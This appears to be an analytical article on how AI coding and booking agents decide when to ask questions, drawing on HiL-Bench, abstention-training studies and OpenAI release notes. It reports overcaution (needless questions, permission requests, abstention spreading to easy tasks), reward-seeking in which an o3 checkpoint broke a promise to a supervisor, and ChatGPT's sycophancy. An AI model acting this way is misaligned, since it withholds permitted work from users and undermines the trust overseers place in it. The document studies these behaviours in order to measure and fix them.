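The largest public test of these skills for coding agents comes from the company Scale AI. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 150 software engineering tasks and 150 database tasks and put gaps in them. In the database tasks, the agent has to answer a question by writing a query in the language SQL. There are 1,131 gaps, or about 3.8 per task:

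- 42% are missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't say how quick.
- 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", which different users might define differently.
- 22% are contradictions, such as a request for northern California schools that names southern ones.

Human reviewers checked that each gap was realistic, blocked the task and had a single correct answer that the agent could neither find nor guess. They rejected gaps with common default answers, such as three retries, because an experienced developer would guess those answers. Reference models had to pass a task no more than 5% of the time when they couldn't ask questions. At least one model's pass rate had to approach 90% when it was given every answer.

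An agent discovers most of the gaps only after it starts work. For example, it might open the database and find seven similar rating columns with no indication of which one to use. Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and a way to ask questions, but no access to the databases. Its recall dropped from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

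The agent asks questions by calling a tool named ask_human. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, answers in place of a human. It compares the question with a list of the task's gaps and sample questions for each one. If the question targets a gap, the tool returns the answer prepared for that gap. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A question that is too broad gets no answer, and a question that covers two gaps gets an answer to only one.

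The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low when either is low. Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. An ordinary average would be 44%, but Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

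The first results, from April 2026, were poor. The pass rates below are pass@3.

| Model | Pass rate with all facts | Pass rate when it must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
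| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| Software tasks | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

The two GPT models asked few questions, but more than half of them uncovered a gap. On the database tasks, Gemini found about as many gaps as Claude but needed two more questions per task. The pass rates are much lower than recall because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it finds all four only 14% of the time.

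Ask-F1 and the pass rate can also rank models differently. On the software tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but the highest pass rate. A designer who chose a checkpoint by Ask-F1 alone might therefore discard the one that passes the most tasks.

These scores are now out of date. On 5 December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.33% and Grok 4.7 at 76.00%. The figures appear to be pass@3 over both kinds of task, since the entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex match the paper's combined scores. When the best agents have to ask for missing facts, they now score about as high as Claude Opus 4.6 did in April when it was given every fact, which was about 80% over both kinds of task. Better models don't explain all of the rise. Claude Opus 4.6 itself scores 38.33% on the leaderboard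 but 24% in the paper, so something about the test probably changed too.

The benchmark cannot measure selectivity, because every task on which it scores questions has at least three gaps. An agent that asks needless questions about complete requests could still rank first.

### Turning Ask-F1 into a reward

Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions. Ask-F1 gives an agent one number at the end of an episode, which is little to learn from, so they split it into parts:

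- +0.3 for each question that hits a gap
- −0.1 for each question that misses or repeats one already answered
- at the end, the share of the task's gaps that the agent found

If h is the chance that a question hits a new gap, the average reward for asking it is 0.3h − 0.1(1 − h), which is positive when h is above 25%. The final reward lowers that threshold. In a task with four gaps, each hit adds another 0.25, so the average becomes 0.55h − 0.1(1 − h), which is positive when h is above about 15%. The threshold is about 14% with three gaps and 17% with five.

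An agent that never asks earns 0, so an agent whose hit rate is below the threshold does better by not asking. Trinh and colleagues give the final reward only if the agent has found at least one gap, which they say prevents agents from avoiding questions. But the condition makes no difference on these tasks, because the final reward is based on the share of gaps found, which is already 0 for an agent that finds none. Before using a reward like this, a designer should measure the untrained model's hit rate. If it is around 10%, training may well teach the model to stop asking before it learns to ask well.

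The reward also ranks some behaviour differently from Ask-F1. The agent that found four of five gaps with 50 questions would earn 1.2 for its hits, lose 4.6 for its misses and gain 0.8 at the end, for a total of −2.6. That is a lower reward than it would get for asking nothing, yet its Ask-F1 of 14.5% is higher than the zero it would get for finding nothing. With 20 misses instead of 46, the agent would break even. A real colleague would probably lose patience well before the twentieth irrelevant question, so a penalty of 0.1 per miss is small if it is meant to represent a person's time.

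The team trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, separately on database tasks and software tasks, using 120 tasks of each kind for training and 30 others for testing. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Pass rates also rose, although the reward did not depend on completing the task. Training on only one kind of task also improved the model's questions on the other.

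Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve by itself. That may be right, but both kinds of task use the same ask_human tool and the same judge. The model could instead have learned what sort of question the judge accepts, or that asking is usually rewarded, and either would carry over from one kind of task to the other. Running the trained model on the complete versions of the same tasks would help settle this, because a model that had learned only to ask more would ask there too. The test also has only 30 tasks, so each one changes the pass rate by more than 3 percentage points.

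### Instructions can change the numbers too

The number of questions an agent asks can change a great deal without any training. *HiL-Dynamics*, a May 2026 follow-up by Trinh, Luu and colleagues, ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding harnesses. With its default instructions, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, asked 0.5 questions per run and had a pass@3 of about 7%. When the team gave it a custom question tool and told it that it must ask questions or fail the task, it asked 4.7 questions per run and its pass@3 rose to 53%.

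Similar instructions had much less effect on Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, which asked only 0.9 more questions per run and reached 12%. It responded better when the team removed a sentence that let it skip a question if it thought the answer was in the code. Its best result was 15%, up from 3%. The harness also affected when agents asked questions. GPT-5.5 tended to ask early in the original benchmark's harness and to explore first in Codex.

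A designer should keep the harness and its instructions fixed between checkpoints and save a copy of both with the results. Otherwise, the effect of an edit to the system prompt could look like an effect of training.

### The pattern each failure leaves

The numbers in this table are invented, and cover 100 probe pairs. Each incomplete task is missing one fact, and the agent asks at most one question per task. An agent that doesn't get the fact guesses correctly half the time.

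| Behaviour | Ask rate, ambiguous | Ask rate, clear | Selectivity | Precision | Recall | Redundant or repeated | Success, ambiguous | Usual position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful questions | 85% | 5% | 80 points | 89% | 80% | 2% | 90% | Before the first step that needs the answer |
| Over-asking | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 52% | 86% | 4% | 93% | Before any step that could go wrong |
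| Routine offers | 98% | 98% | 0 points | 2% | 4% | 1% | 52% | After the result |
| Needless permission requests | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 6% | 8% | 10% | 54% | Just before a payment or deletion |
| Redundant questions | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 30% | 42% | 65% | 71% | Before the agent checks its files |
| Vague questions | 85% | 15% | 70 points | 22% | 22% | 5% | 61% | In the first message |
| Help-avoidance | 12% | 1% | 11 points | 77% | 10% | 0% | 55% | Almost never asks |

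The over-asking agent has the highest success rate, so a designer who looks only at success would choose it. Its unnecessary questions show up in the ask rate on clear tasks. Vague questions are easy to miss because an agent that always asks "Could you tell me more?" about incomplete requests has nearly the same selectivity as one that asks useful questions. It notices the gaps, but its questions don't fill them. An agent that avoids asking for help has high precision, since the few questions it still asks are usually the obvious ones.

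Real agents often combine these behaviours. Suppose an agent asks excellent clarifying questions but also ends every reply with "Would you like me to book a hotel?" Its ask rate is 100% on every kind of task, so its selectivity is zero. Developers should therefore label each question in the log as a clarifying question, a permission request or a routine offer, and calculate the measures separately for each type.

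If recall falls during training while precision rises, the agent may be dropping its harder questions. If the ask rate rises equally on both halves of the probe set, the agent is probably learning that asking is rewarded regardless of the request.

### What a judge can miss

Sorting thousands of questions by hand at every checkpoint is too slow, so a language model usually does it. The log then includes the model's mistakes, and if the model also supplies the reward, those mistakes affect what the agent learns.

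The team compared the judge in HiL-Bench with human labels and found a precision of 97% and a recall of 91%. So it rarely accepted a bad question, but it rejected about one good question in eleven. Trinh and colleagues consider wrongly rejecting a question the more harmful mistake, yet their judge makes it more often. If the judge's errors are independent, an agent that asks one good question about each of four gaps gets all four answers only 69% of the time. When the judge rejects a good question, the agent has to rephrase it, which lowers the agent's precision, or carry on without the answer.

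A judge with a fixed list of gaps also can't credit a question about a gap that isn't on the list. An agent might ask about a real security problem and receive "irrelevant question" and a penalty. Training on that penalty would discourage the agent from raising problems that nobody anticipated, which are some of the most useful to hear about.

A judge that sees only the agent's question can't tell whether the answer was in the user's calendar, so it will accept redundant questions. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, the judge reads the user's query and the agent's full response, and counts a question only if it comes before a full answer or replaces one. A routine offer at the end of an answer would not count. That rule suits a study of ambiguous queries, but it would make the same judge prompt useless for finding routine offers.

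HiL-Bench used a language model to sort more than 3,600 agent failures into categories and find out why they happened. The model's classifications agreed almost perfectly across repeated runs, with a kappa of 0.928 (1 would be perfect agreement). This shows that the model is consistent, but it could make the same mistake every time. The team also checked random samples by hand, which is better evidence of accuracy.

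One of the best-known findings from that analysis is that in 45% of its "alignment failures", Claude recognized it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. That percentage represents nine of 20 database failures, in runs where Claude had no tool for asking. When it had the tool, it did the same in eight of 20.

A designer can catch many of these errors by reading a random sample at each checkpoint, perhaps 50 questions the judge accepted, 50 it rejected and 50 ambiguous tasks in which the agent asked nothing. The silent episodes are important because a judge that scores only questions misses them. Using different judges for the reward and the log also helps. If the same model does both, an agent that has learned to exploit the judge's mistakes will appear to be improving.

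## Asking to avoid the risk of a wrong answer

An agent that asks too many questions may be responding sensibly to its reward. If a wrong answer loses points and a question doesn't, asking is the safe choice on a hard task. This becomes a problem when the agent also asks on tasks it could have finished alone.

Most experiments on this problem study abstaining, where the model says "I don't know" and the attempt ends. Asking is similar, but an agent that gets a reply still has to do the task and may get it wrong. Asking therefore avoids the risk of a wrong answer only if the question itself earns a reward, as in AskBench, or if the attempt ends with the question. The results on abstaining apply best to those cases.

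### How the habit starts and spreads

Suppose the flight agent has to find the cheapest route through four cities in six days. The request is complete, but the task is hard. Out of eight attempts, six give a wrong route (−1 each) and two ask the user to simplify the trip and then stop (0 each). Under GRPO, each question gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong route −0.58. No attempt found the right route, so training reinforces only the questions.

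Lowering the reward for asking doesn't help here. If asking earned −0.9 instead of 0, GRPO would still produce exactly the same scores, because it divides by the standard deviation.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *TruthRL* that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions push the model towards abstaining, while groups that also contain a right answer push it away. But one right answer isn't always enough to push it away. In a group with one right answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention still scores +0.90. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that the first kind of group was the main influence on abstaining early in training.

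This explains why an agent asks on hard tasks, but not why it asks on easy ones. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate setting for each question would learn to abstain on the hard questions and keep answering the easy ones. A real model uses the same weights for every question, so training it to abstain on hard questions can make it abstain everywhere.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. They also tracked 500 other questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the team forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000, which showed that this signal had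 caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

Training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but this may not prevent the problem, because Che and colleagues show that the penalty's pull fades as the model stops answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero because silence loses no points, so the training curve appears to show improvement. A larger model with 7 billion parameters started answering again only after more than 6,000 steps. The team had chosen a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and the first word of each model's output determined whether it answered. An agent that can phrase its questions freely might behave differently.

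### Abstain-R1 and the penalty for needless abstention

*Abstain-R1*, from April 2026, comes closer to asking than most work on abstention, because its model has to explain what is missing. One example question requires the value of x² + y but never defines y. The right response is "I don't know", followed by a clarification that y is undefined.

The team first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on worked examples, then used GRPO on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. On an answerable question, the model earned:

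- 1 for the right answer
- 0 for a wrong answer
- −1 for "I don't know"

On an unanswerable question, the model earned 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model accepted the clarification. Any other response earned 0. Correct formatting added 1 to the reward, whether or not the question was answerable.

The team also trained versions with a smaller penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, and one with no penalty:

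| Version | Right answers, answerable | False refusals, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained with a correct clarification, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Without the penalty, the model abstained on more than a third of the questions it should have answered, and its accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. This is unsurprising given the reward. Suppose the model estimates a 30% chance that a question is unanswerable, and would get it right 40% of the time if it is answerable. Answering earns 0.28 on average, while abstaining with a good clarification earns 0.30. A penalty of 0.5 for abstaining on answerable questions lowers the average for abstaining to −0.05. This may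 be why most of the improvement came from raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5.

The penalty also made the model worse at handling unanswerable questions. It abstained on fewer of them, and the share with a correct clarification fell from 63.8% to 55.1%. The version with a penalty of 1 abstained on more unanswerable questions than the version with 0.5, which the incentive doesn't explain, so differences of a few percentage points here may be noise.

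The paper concludes that the final model preserves performance on answerable questions, but this is true only in comparison with the untrained model. A version trained without any unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right and refused only 0.5%, so learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about ten points, even with the strongest penalty. Another version, which skipped the worked examples, learned to decline but not to say what it needed. It abstained on 65.1% of unanswerable questions and gave a correct clarification on only 8.5%.

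### Three-level rewards

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with search results supplied. They used the TruthRL reward, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the trained model abstained 84.5% of the time.

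They also varied the credit for abstaining. The break-even column below follows from the rule for asking and stopping:

| Credit for abstaining | Break-even chance of being right | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the credit for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 increased abstention by 8.6 percentage points, and nearly all of the added abstentions replaced wrong answers. Raising it again to 0.5 added 9.7 points, of which 6.1 replaced right answers. This second increase moved the break-even point from 50% to 75%, so the model should have given up answers that had a 50–75% chance of being right, and about 63% of those it gave up were right. Wei and colleagues describe this as excessive abstention, but training seems to have produced the behavior the reward favored,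 so reducing abstention would mean changing the credit.

Gao and colleagues got much worse results with the same three levels on a different set of factual questions, which the models answered without search results. Llama's abstention rate rose from 6.0% to 53.6%, and its accuracy fell from 38.7% to 34.9%. Qwen2.5-7B ended up abstaining on 83.0% of questions, and its accuracy fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. With the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Every attempt then earned the same reward, so GRPO had no differences in reward to train on.

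Llama also abstained more often on tasks outside the training set. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, its abstention rate rose from 2.1% to 28.1% and its accuracy fell by 10.9 points. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems that it mostly got right, its abstention rate rose only to 3.0% and its accuracy improved slightly.

The models' starting accuracy may explain why the two studies differ. Before training, Llama with search results was right on about 53% of the CRAG questions it answered, just above the break-even point of 50%. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the figures were about 41% for Llama and 34% for Qwen, so answering everything lost points on average. Che and colleagues identify this as a condition for collapse. Qwen's results in *TruthRL* also fit this explanation. Without search results, it was right on only 39% of the CRAG questions it answered, and its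 accuracy fell from 30.6% to 24.9% during training.

### Handing over the choice and the blame

An agent may also ask when it is almost certain of the answer, so that the user makes the choice and takes the blame if it is a bad one. Suppose an agent is booking a flight for a user whose calendar shows meetings until 15:00, and it is 97% sure that the user wants the 17:40 flight. It asks anyway, the user picks the 9:10 by mistake, and the error is the user's rather than the agent's. Making the agent more capable wouldn't necessarily stop this, because it was already almost certain which flight to book.

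A reward could plausibly teach an agent to ask questions just to avoid the risk of a wrong answer. In many training setups, a booking counts as right if it matches what the simulated user wants. The agent loses points if it chooses badly but never for a choice the user makes, so letting the user choose is always safer.

Graders might also reward models for leaving decisions to the user. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, marks a model correct when it declines to make an important decision for the user, such as whether to quit a job. Models did this so consistently in early testing that the designers added reasons why the model should decide. Leaving such decisions to the user seems right, but a reward model that learned from judgments like these might also favor asking the user to choose between two nearly identical seats.

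No published study appears to show an agent learning from its reward to offload responsibility. The closest evidence comes from teams of agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running the same model.

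The teams' programs generally caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage. On a second task, a news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

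One attempted remedy, similar to a rule to ask when in doubt, required coders to refer any safety concern to the manager, who would decide what to do. This didn't close the gap on the sepsis task. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more, and worked most reliably when the manager also wrote a safety specification. An agent's question can fail in the same way if the person who receives it assumes the agent has already checked the details.

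This is only indirect evidence about rewards, because Srinivasan and colleagues compared finished models and did not train any. They also point out that staying within an assigned task can be a sensible way to follow instructions.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that agents are strongly motivated to avoid blame. People and Llama 3.3 70B agents made risky decisions in pairs, then divided the credit or blame. The more cautious human partner claimed 47% of the credit on average but accepted only 30% of the blame. The more cautious agent took 43% of each. However, the agents chose the middle of the scale in 74% of trials, so they may have been avoiding taking a position.

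### Finding out why the agent asks

The first check is to compare how often the agent asks with how well it does on its own, using only tasks that include all the information it needs. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then saw the same questions again with the option to abstain. The designer can adapt this method for an agent by running each task perhaps 20 times without letting the agent ask for help, recording the success rate, and then running the task again with asking allowed.

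The ask rates below are invented:

| Success with questions off | Agent that asks only about real gaps | Agent that asks when a task is hard | Agent whose habit has spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30% | 6% | 85% | 97% |
| 30–70% | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 70–95% | 4% | 15% | 92% |
| 95–100% | 3% | 4% | 90% |

The agent in the third column is avoiding risk, much as the formula for asking and stopping predicts, so the designer should look at the penalty for wrong answers and the credit for asking. The agent in the last column asks even on tasks it almost always completes. If it should answer those tasks under the formula, its asking more likely comes from the kind of spread that Che and colleagues found, and a small change to the credit for asking may have little effect.

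The designer should draw the same curve for the untrained agent, since some of the pattern may predate the reward. Before training, the model in *When to Ask, When to Answer* asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous cases. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured how confident models had to be to make a decision themselves instead of referring it to a person. This threshold differed by 38 percentage points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, and by 25 between two sizes of Qwen3.5.

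The second check is a forced-answer run, in which the designer reruns the tasks on which the agent asked, this time without the option to ask. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) did this with questions on which models had chosen "Unknown". Without that option, the models were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper concludes that the models were biased towards abstaining rather than unable to answer. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a model that is right 66% of the time should abstain if the break-even point is 75%. The designer therefore needs to compare the forced-answer success rate with the break-even point as well as with chance.

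Asking the agent why it asked is a poor substitute. The models in that study explained 94.6–100% of their abstentions by saying that the question had no answer. The forced-answer run could also include some tasks that really lack a needed fact. If the agent does well on those too, it may be finding the missing fact somewhere in the task.

The third check is to change the grading rule and see whether the agent's questions change with it. The simplest way is to state the rule in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* includes two useful wordings, both with a break-even point of 75%. One deducts 3 points for a mistake and gives 0 for "I don't know", while the other gives 0 for a mistake and 0.75 for "I don't know". An agent that abstains more under one wording is reacting to the phrasing, so the designer should measure that effect before changing the threshold.

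A capable model may recognize a grading rule stated in its prompt as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this by changing the model's beliefs through training and leaving grading rules out of the prompt. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other read the reverse.

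Because the documents put the grader in conflict with leadership, a model that follows the grader is more clearly pursuing reward. If they described only the grader, a well-meaning model might infer that everyone wants what the grader rewards, and change its behaviour to be helpful.

The team tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task. A late checkpoint broke the promise in 87% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

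The same method should work for questions, although nobody seems to have tried it. One copy would learn that graders give credit for questions while users prefer the agent to get on with clear tasks, and the other would learn the reverse. Comparing how often the two copies ask on clear tasks would show how much asking depends on beliefs about the grader. To test offloading, one copy would learn that the grader judges how the trip turns out, no matter who chose the flight, and the other would learn that the grader judges only whether the agent followed the user's choice.

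The reward could still be responsible even if the ask rate doesn't change. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can do what earns reward without having any concept of reward. An agent that learned to ask without such a concept would keep asking regardless of what it believed about the grader.

### Repairs and their side effects

The most direct repair is to penalize asking on tasks known to be clear, as *Abstain-R1* does. This requires reliable labels and can make the agent miss real gaps. Lowering the credit for every question requires no such labels, but in the *TruthRL* experiment it mostly replaced abstentions with wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also makes this credit adjustable.

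The credit for abstaining can instead depend on how well the agent does on each task. In *TIAR*, it is 1 when all the agent's attempts at answering fail, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. *KARL* uses only two values, −1 if any attempt in the group is right and 1 if none is.

Training with this rule alone lowered Llama's accuracy from 38.7% to 36.0%. Gao and colleagues therefore added an earlier stage in which, for half the questions, a right answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0. After both stages, Llama answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly, and abstained on 40.6%. When the first stage used the simpler reward for all the questions, Llama stopped abstaining and never started again, because none of its attempts included an abstention to reward. The model trained with the mixed first stage was still much less accurate than one trained only to answer, which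 got 56.3% right but 43.7% wrong.

The rule in *KARL* could discourage necessary clarifying questions if a designer applied it to them. When a user asks for "the Friday flight" and there are two, the agent will probably guess correctly in some of its eight attempts. The rule would then count the task as one the agent can do, and penalize asking as heavily as booking the wrong flight. Such rules are safer when used only on tasks that include all the information the agent needs.

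Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. The developer later sets the confidence level below which the model abstains. With this method, the share of questions their small model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) also argues for improving the calibration of the model's confidence first, because this improves an agent's requests for help more than a better decision rule does.

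The reward for being right has to count for more than the reward for accurate confidence. Otherwise, on hard questions, a model can gain by getting worse at answering and honestly reporting low confidence. Something like this may have happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). After training with two standard confidence scores, Qwen3 4B went from abstaining on 3% of mathematics problems to abstaining on about 99%, including easy ones. Even when the two rewards are weighted correctly, an agent can't learn from its confidence what to ask or whether the user would know. For example, an agent that is unsure of its arithmetic gains nothing by asking a traveller to check it.

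*Reasoning While Asking* (2026) rewards good questions only when the final answer is correct, so an agent can't earn a reward by asking and then giving up. Even a good question will probably go unrewarded if the agent then makes an unrelated mistake. On hard tasks, where that happens often, the agent would get little practice at asking well.

Some agents may not need a new reward. In *Act or Escalate?*, stating the costs and letting the model reason longer brought its decisions close to optimal, and training on worked examples improved them further. But the model was making yes-or-no predictions with fixed, known costs, and most agents face costs that are harder to state.

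### When frequent asking is right

An agent that asks on most tasks may be right to do so. Under one scoring rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. Even a model that is right 80% of the time scores higher by abstaining every time if it can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

High stakes could also justify the model that Wei and colleagues considered too cautious, which was trained with a credit of 0.5 for abstaining. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, that model would gain a net 3.1 points over 100 questions, while their preferred model would lose 1.6. For a nonrefundable fare or a drug dose, the cautious model may be the better choice.

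The risk of a serious mistake justifies asking only if the question can prevent the mistake. If an agent gets a certain kind of booking right 99.9% of the time when it has to answer without asking, then asking is worthwhile only if a mistake is at least about a thousand times as bad as a question, even if the user's answer is always right. A designer whose agent asks often should therefore estimate how bad its mistakes are before trying to make it ask less.

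## Routine follow-up offers and permission requests

An agent that asks questions to avoid wrong answers asks more of them on hard tasks than on easy ones, but routine offers appear on both. When a user asks for the capital of Italy, the chatbot answers "Rome" and adds, "Would you like me to suggest some sights?" It adds similar offers after recipes, translations and flight bookings. A chat user can quickly skip these offers, but the same habit in an agent can delay the work. If the agent stops to ask, "Would you like me to run the tests?", the tests don't run until the user comes back.

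### ChatGPT's closing lines

In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, a text said to be the model's system prompt circulated online. It instructed the model not to use phrases such as "would you like me to". Some readers questioned whether the text was authentic, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI told the model. If it was genuine, OpenAI already saw such offers as a problem and was trying to stop them.

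Later offers took the form of endings that began "If you want". On 16 March 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that would reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". The first is an ordinary offer, while the other two hold back something the model could have told the user at once. On 5 May, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model and said the model asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. Neither note gives a cause or a rate, so the size of the change is unknown.

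The company's advice to developers suggests that the habit hasn't gone away. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The guide includes sample instructions to counter this. Under one, if the model is about to finish with a suggested next step, a plan or a request for a routine decision, it should take the step itself, provided it has the authority. Under another, it should not "offer to do the work" unless it has no way to proceed. Stopping for confirmation is worse for the user than a teaser at the end of a finished answer, because it delays the work itself.

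### Documented causes and guesses

The best evidence on causes is indirect and comes from an earlier problem with ChatGPT's tone. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the company trained its chat models at the time. OpenAI first trained a model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The signals measured whether replies were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked them.

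An update to ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thinks the user ratings probably made the shift in tone worse. OpenAI doesn't mention closing offers in its account, and the idea that users or paid raters like a polite ending, and taught the model to add one, is a guess.

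Even a slight preference for offers would be enough to reinforce them, though, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a reward model gives 0.51 to four answers that end with an offer and 0.50 to four equally good ones that don't. The answers with offers then score +1 and the others −1. Real answers also differ in other ways, and those differences would swamp a gap of 0.01 within a single group. But the other features that raise the reward vary from task to task, while an offer fits almost any request and raises the reward slightly each time.

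Users most readily explain these endings as a way to drive engagement. Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT’s Teaser-Style Follow-Ups* reports that people on forums such as Reddit called the endings annoying and engagement-driven, and that some said they had stopped using ChatGPT. Those complaints are evidence of how users felt about the endings, but not of how the endings arose.

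OpenAI documents that it looked at usage patterns, thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences when it tried a candidate model on a small number of users before launch. Usage could therefore influence which model the company released even if no reward measured it. OpenAI's account doesn't show that it rewarded longer conversations, or that the usage figures favoured models that made offers. The sycophantic update did well in these tests. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy that could have settled the matter. A habit of ending replies with offers or permission requests could reach release in the same way if nobody counted how often replies ended that way.

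Imitation could also explain these offers. If the ideal responses used in the first stage of training often ended with an offer, the model would learn to end that way before any reward applied. The documentation describes that stage but not what its examples looked like.

The evidence that instructions can cause the habit is more direct, although the experiments are small. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) ran five shopping scenarios with and without instructions to act as a seller. The model proposed a concrete next step, such as starting a trial, in two scenarios without the instructions and in all five with them. With so few scenarios, this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.25). In one scenario, the model offered to ship a cable although it had no tool for shipping.

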